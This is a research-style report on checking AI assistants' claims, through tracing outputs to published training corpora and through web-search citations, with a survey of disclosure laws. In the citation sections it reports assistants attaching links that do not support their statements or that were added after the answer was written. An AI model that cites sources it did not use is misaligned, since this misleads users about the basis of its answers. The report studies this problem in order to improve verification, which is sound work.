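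Researchers can gauge wider interest with a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which they stage part of what participants take to be a working system. They can learn whether people find an idea interesting before anyone has built it, and what people would do with the results. But even if people judged claims better with documents the researchers supplied, a real system might not find equally good ones.

### Choices for an interface

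The clearest lesson is that a tracing tool should show the relevant passage next to the claim, with enough surrounding text to reveal whether the passage is later corrected or is about a different subject. A link to the full document is also useful, but most people will not follow it. Checking a claim against ten Wikipedia paragraphs took people 2.5 minutes, and at that rate an answer with ten claims would take 25 minutes to check. A tool could instead let users select the one claim that matters to them and show two or three good passages for it.

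It may also help to show the passages before any summary of them. In all three experiments that varied explanations, there were signs that an explanation can weaken people's use of evidence. People who had links agreed with more wrong answers when they also had an explanation, and people in the study by Warren and colleagues opened fewer documents when they had one. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, adding an explanation to the passages made people less accurate when the explanation was wrong, though more accurate when it was right. Showing arguments on both sides instead lowered accuracy in the same experiment from 87 to 73 per cent in cases where the single explanation would have been right.

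Three of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. One had more than two thirds of South Americans living in Brazil but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. Contradictions should therefore be prominent, and a tool could place a passage that contradicts the model's output directly beside the relevant sentence.

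Marking claims that have no supporting passage is harder to get right. Li and Aral tested something similar by colouring text according to the model's confidence. Trust fell when they marked only the uncertain parts, and fell by less when they marked the confident parts too. People shown the colours clicked less and spent less time on the answer, so the warning did not lead them to investigate. Training corpora also lack matches for many true claims. In the invented example of 1,000 claims, marking every claim without a match would flag 80 false claims but also cast doubt on 360 true ones. "No supporting passage found" would be a fairer label than "unsupported", and it should come with a way to search elsewhere.

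The participants who wanted to see the names of sources had a good point. A tool should show who published a passage and when, and whether it comes from the article or from a reader's comment below it. The tool could also grade the source, but these experiments didn't test grades, and a grade might raise users' trust even if they don't read it, just as a citation does. The tool would have to show the reasons for each grade.

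Labels should also distinguish whether a document matches the answer's wording, supports its claims or influenced the model's output. Liu and colleagues use brighter highlights in OLMoTrace for documents that are more relevant to the whole answer, and a user could easily mistake the brightest text for the best-supported claim. A plain label such as "same wording" would make this mistake less likely.

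Researchers could test how different sources affect people's judgments by showing them the same answers, some true and some false, with different documents. One group would see no documents, a second would see documents with matching wording, a third would see passages that support or contradict the claim, and a fourth would see documents traced from another person's answer. If people accepted as many claims with these unrelated documents as with the matching ones, the mere presence of sources would explain the effect. The researchers would have to report accuracy separately for true and false claims, because a tool that made people believe everything would score well whenever most of the answers were true.

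## Which models can be traced, and what can users of the others check?

Every tracing method needs the training corpus, so outsiders can trace a model's outputs only if its developer has published that corpus, which few developers have done. For the most widely used assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only the developer has the corpus.

### Models with a published corpus

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) reviewed the documentation of 41 model releases up to August 2026. Anyone can download the parameters of all 41. For 14 of them, including releases in the OLMo, K2 and Marin families, the developers had also published enough for outsiders to reproduce the pretraining data. The other 27, which include models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, did not meet that standard. Islam and Zaman sorted the models into these two groups partly by whether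 their data was available, so a clean split is expected. The review covers only a selection of releases, so there may be more than 14 traceable models.

To trace a model's outputs, users need a searchable index of its training data as well as the data itself. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the developer of K2-V2, a model with 70 billion parameters, released all of the model's data, from 12 trillion pretraining tokens to the examples for supervised fine-tuning. At seven bytes per token, an infini-gram index of the pretraining text would take up 84 terabytes, which few users could store. Ai2 runs OLMoTrace for its own models, so their users don't have to store an index. Even with an index, users could trace some K2-V2 outputs no further than its fine-tuning examples, which came from GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model whose training data is unpublished.

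*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model for which outsiders can rebuild about 99 per cent of the pretraining data. The exception is Genios, a commercially licensed collection that made up 1.3 per cent of the tokens in the first training phase. Users can search the rest for a document that supports a claim, but if they find none, there could still be one in Genios. For Instella-MoE, the developers released the mixture of datasets, the training code and copies of the model from every major training stage, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

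The European Open Source AI Index lists the data for a base model and the data for the finished assistant as separate items. The distinction is useful for tracing because a developer may publish one without the other. The wrong knowledge cutoff that OLMo 2 gave, for instance, appeared in its post-training examples, which a search of the pretraining data alone would have missed.

Developers sometimes disclose less about a new model than about its predecessor. Islam and Zaman scored each release on 24 points of disclosure and compared successive releases in the same family. The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in 6. The report on the first Llama model named its data sources and the share of each, while later reports gave only broad descriptions or shares by category.

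Companies as a whole have also become less open. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the average score of the developers they rated fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, with training data among the least open subjects. Some of the fall may reflect new and harder questions in the 2025 edition, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports low scores on data for all three years of the index.

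### Why developers keep their data secret

Cheng and colleagues give three main reasons for secrecy: competition, legal liability and privacy. Grok's developer, xAI, cites competition in a motion for a preliminary injunction (January 2026). It argues that a developer who finds good data that its rivals lack can build a model that answers in ways theirs cannot, so disclosing details of the datasets would give competitors "a roadmap".

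Developers also have copyright reasons not to release their training data. A searchable corpus would let authors and publishers find their works in it and use the results in court. Publishing the corpus would also mean distributing those works, which a developer may have no right to do even if it was allowed to train on them. Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because a corpus can contain personal details and users' conversations that people never agreed to make public.

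These reasons apply to some documents more than others. Letting users search the Wikipedia articles in a corpus would reveal very little to rivals and expose no private conversations, so partial access is worth considering.

### Tracing by the developer

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a developer could offer tracing without publishing its corpus, either by letting users trace answers to selected training examples or by returning the source of a document instead of its text.

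If the service searches only selected documents, a missing match is weaker evidence that the training data lacks support for a claim, because the support may be in the documents that remain closed. If it returns only a web address, the user has to open the page, which may have changed or disappeared since training. Either way, users would have to trust the developer to search everything it says it searches, including documents that might embarrass it. An outside auditor with access to the corpus could test this by running the same queries and comparing the results.

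A service that confirms exact matches could also leak the text it is meant to protect. Someone who knows the first few words of a private document could guess the next word until one matches, then repeat this to rebuild the document word by word. The developer could limit the number of queries or leave private documents out of the index.

Ai2 already runs a text search of this kind over trillions of tokens, so it needs no new technology. Tracing influence is harder. Cheng and colleagues estimate that compressed gradients for 60 billion training sequences, at 16,384 numbers each, would take up about a petabyte, which implies only one byte per number. In mid-2024 they expected efficient and accurate methods for the largest models to take another two to five years. They think the main obstacle to public access is that companies can't or won't share their training data.

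### Attribution through a stand-in model

Another proposal is meant for models whose parameters are secret. An outsider trains a second, often smaller, model on the same data, then calculates influence from that second model's gradients. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested this with TRAK in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025).

They used Park and colleagues' test, but with scores from the stand-in. They checked whether the summed scores for 50 random subsets of the data predicted how the original model's outputs ranked after retraining on each subset. A rank correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and 0 would be no better than chance.

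| Original model | Stand-in | Size compared with original | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design | 100% | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | Very small GPT-2 | 3% | 0.104 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 100% | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 1.5% | 0.212 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.099 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.1% | 0.054 |

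A stand-in's similarity in design to the original model mattered more than its size. TinyResNet did twice as well as ResNet-18, which has about 150 times as many parameters. Zhang, Deng and colleagues also trained stand-ins to imitate the original model's outputs, which an outsider could do by sending it questions. This made the outputs more alike but hardly improved the influence scores; two models can give the same answers and still have very different gradients.

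DistilGPT2 thus preserved nearly all of the accuracy of a full-size stand-in, but that accuracy was low. Even a model of the same design reached only 0.169. In a related test, a GPT-2 model that had not yet trained on the dataset scored 0.182, slightly more than one that had (0.161). Such scores can help a developer choose useful training data, as they did in one experiment, but they are poor evidence of why a particular model gave a particular answer. Zhang, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure averages over retrained copies of a model and does not test explanations of a single finished one.

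The method also assumes that the outsider has all the training data. It could help with a model whose developer publishes the data but keeps the parameters secret, which is the reverse of the usual situation. (The GPT-2 experiment used fewer than 5,000 training passages, so an outsider would also face a far larger task with a modern assistant.)

Users of a closed assistant can still search an open corpus, such as OLMo's. OLMo's corpus probably shares many web pages with a commercial assistant's, and a document that supports a claim does so whichever model made the claim. But finding such a document does not show what the assistant learned from. A missing match means even less than it does for OLMo, because the assistant may have trained on books or licensed archives that are not in OLMo's corpus.

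### What disclosure laws provide

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary has to cover 12 topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, for which a range is enough
- whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information
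- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law does not require a list of the works in the datasets. An earlier version of the bill would have required a description of each dataset, according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, but the legislature replaced this with the looser wording. The firm asks whether a list of sources would be enough without showing who supplied which dataset.

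The resulting summaries are broad. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary, which groups the data for its systems under headings such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The summary dates the start of collection to around 2018. A user who doubts a date of birth in a model's answer can't use this summary to check whether any training document stated it.

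xAI has challenged the law in court. It argues that California is taking its trade secrets without compensation, that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and that the required level of detail is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order as criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The outcome could matter beyond California. LawAI warns that some of xAI's arguments, if the courts accepted them, would call many other proposed transparency rules for AI into question.

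xAI also contends that consumers care more about how a model performs than about its datasets. For checking a claim, it is right that such a summary is of little use, but this is because the summary contains so little. A summary vague enough to give nothing away to competitors is also too vague to lead a reader to a document.

The European Union's AI Act likewise requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary is more specific than the Californian law. It requires developers to name large public datasets and to list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content scraped from them. Smaller companies have to list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

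A list of domains gives a user somewhere to look, unlike a heading such as "public material", but it does not identify the pages the developer used or show their text at the time. If the list includes an online encyclopedia and the user doubts that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, the user can open the encyclopedia's article about her, but could have done that without the list. For an obscure claim, the only relevant page may be on a smaller domain that the developer did not have to name. Both laws are more useful for other purposes, such as giving authors a first indication that a developer may have used their work.

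### How search citations work

Most users of closed assistants will see a different kind of source, the search citation. Many assistants can now search the web before they answer. Hardinges and Bejan (2026), in *Attribution in the Age of AI*, an article for Creative Commons, explain how Claude produces links to the pages it finds. In outline, the process is:

1. The user asks a question, and the assistant turns it into one or more search queries.
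2. A search engine returns web pages or passages from the user's own files.
3. A program splits them into chunks and gives each chunk an identifier.
4. The model receives the chunks together with the question and writes its answer.
5. The model adds the identifiers of the chunks that it presents as support for a claim.
6. The program turns these identifiers into links.

Some systems also quote the page. Claude's Citations feature copies the words from the stored chunk, so the quotation matches the source exactly. Small models from the company Pleias instead generate the quotation along with the answer. This lets them quote a passage of any length, but Hardinges and Bejan point out that it cannot guarantee an exact match. The problem is milder than with models that cite from memory, because the Pleias models have the source text in their input.

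Unlike a traced document, a cited page may not be in the model's training corpus and may be newer than the model. It usually shapes the answer directly, because its text is part of the model's input.

That direct influence is much easier to test than the influence of a training document. Someone who controls the system can remove one page from the material given to the model, ask the question again and compare the answers. This is a leave-one-out test that requires no retraining. The answers vary by chance, so the tester would have to repeat the question several times with and without the page, but this might take minutes, while retraining might take months.

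A citation alone does not show that the answer came from the cited page. The model may have produced the answer from its training and added a plausible link, or combined a fact from the page with something it learned in training. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, a program attached the citations only after ChatGPT had finished writing.

### How often do the cited pages hold up?

An assistant with web search may give no source, link to a page that does not exist, or cite a real page that does not support the claim. Hardinges and Bejan mention a study led by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30 per cent of responses from leading models with web search gave no attribution.

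In early 2025, AI search tools often misidentified news articles, and many of their links were broken. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar tested eight of these tools at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. They gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address of each article. Across the 1,600 queries, more than 60 per cent of the answers were wrong. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages.

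The task was to identify an article from a quotation, which most people don't ask an assistant to do. It was still reasonable, because the researchers chose only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original among its first three results.

A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues tested this in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025) by putting 800 medical questions to seven models. They used a language model to judge whether the source supported the statement in about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources, and had doctors check the method. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of responses contained something that the cited sources did not support. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30 per cent of its statements were unsupported,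 and almost half of its responses were not fully supported.

A statement can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. For example, a model may correctly state a medical fact from its training data but link to a page on the same subject that doesn't mention it. Readers can't verify the statement from that page and have to look for evidence elsewhere.

Newer systems have since replaced the ones both audits tested, so today's error rates may be much lower. The audits also measured different things, so combining their results into a single error rate would be misleading. Users can check whether a particular citation is sound by opening it, but they can't inspect a closed assistant's training data.

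### Checking one doubtful claim

Suppose a user doubts a single sentence in an answer. The table compares what the two kinds of source offer.

| | Tracing in an open corpus | Search citation |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Nothing later than the training data | Can include pages published the same day |
| Coverage | All the text in the index, including pages that have since disappeared | A few pages that the search engine found and could open |
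| Quality of sources | Whatever passed the developer's filters | Depends on the search engine's ranking |
| Clue to why the model said it | Text it may have learned from, or an estimate of influence | Text it had available when it answered |

A web search is better than a trace for checking facts that change, because it can find pages newer than the training data. If a model gives the outdated answer that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, a trace will find many pages that agree, which helps explain the mistake. A search will correct it by finding reports of the Paris Games.

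A training corpus and the live web can each contain pages that the other lacks. The corpus may include a local newspaper article that has since vanished from the web, and an exact search will find it if the user has the right wording. The web has pages published since the model was trained, along with pages the developer filtered out of the corpus. Search engines also handle rewording much better than OLMoTrace does.

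Search has an advantage over BM25 in quality because its ranking can account for a site's reputation, whereas BM25 ranks text only by its words. But this is far from a guarantee of quality, because an assistant can retrieve an anonymous comment below a newspaper article, just as a developer's crawler can, and then cite the newspaper.

A search citation can also match a wrong answer, because the assistant may have copied a mistake, such as a wrong birthday, from the cited page. Opening the page shows the user whether the assistant reported it correctly, but much less about whether the page is right. The user needs a second source and, as with tracing, should search for the person rather than the date the assistant gave.

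When an assistant searches the web, its response can mix sentences taken from the retrieved pages with sentences that come from its training. The links show, at best, where the first kind came from. Tracing the second kind requires searching the training data, which only the developer can do if the assistant is closed.
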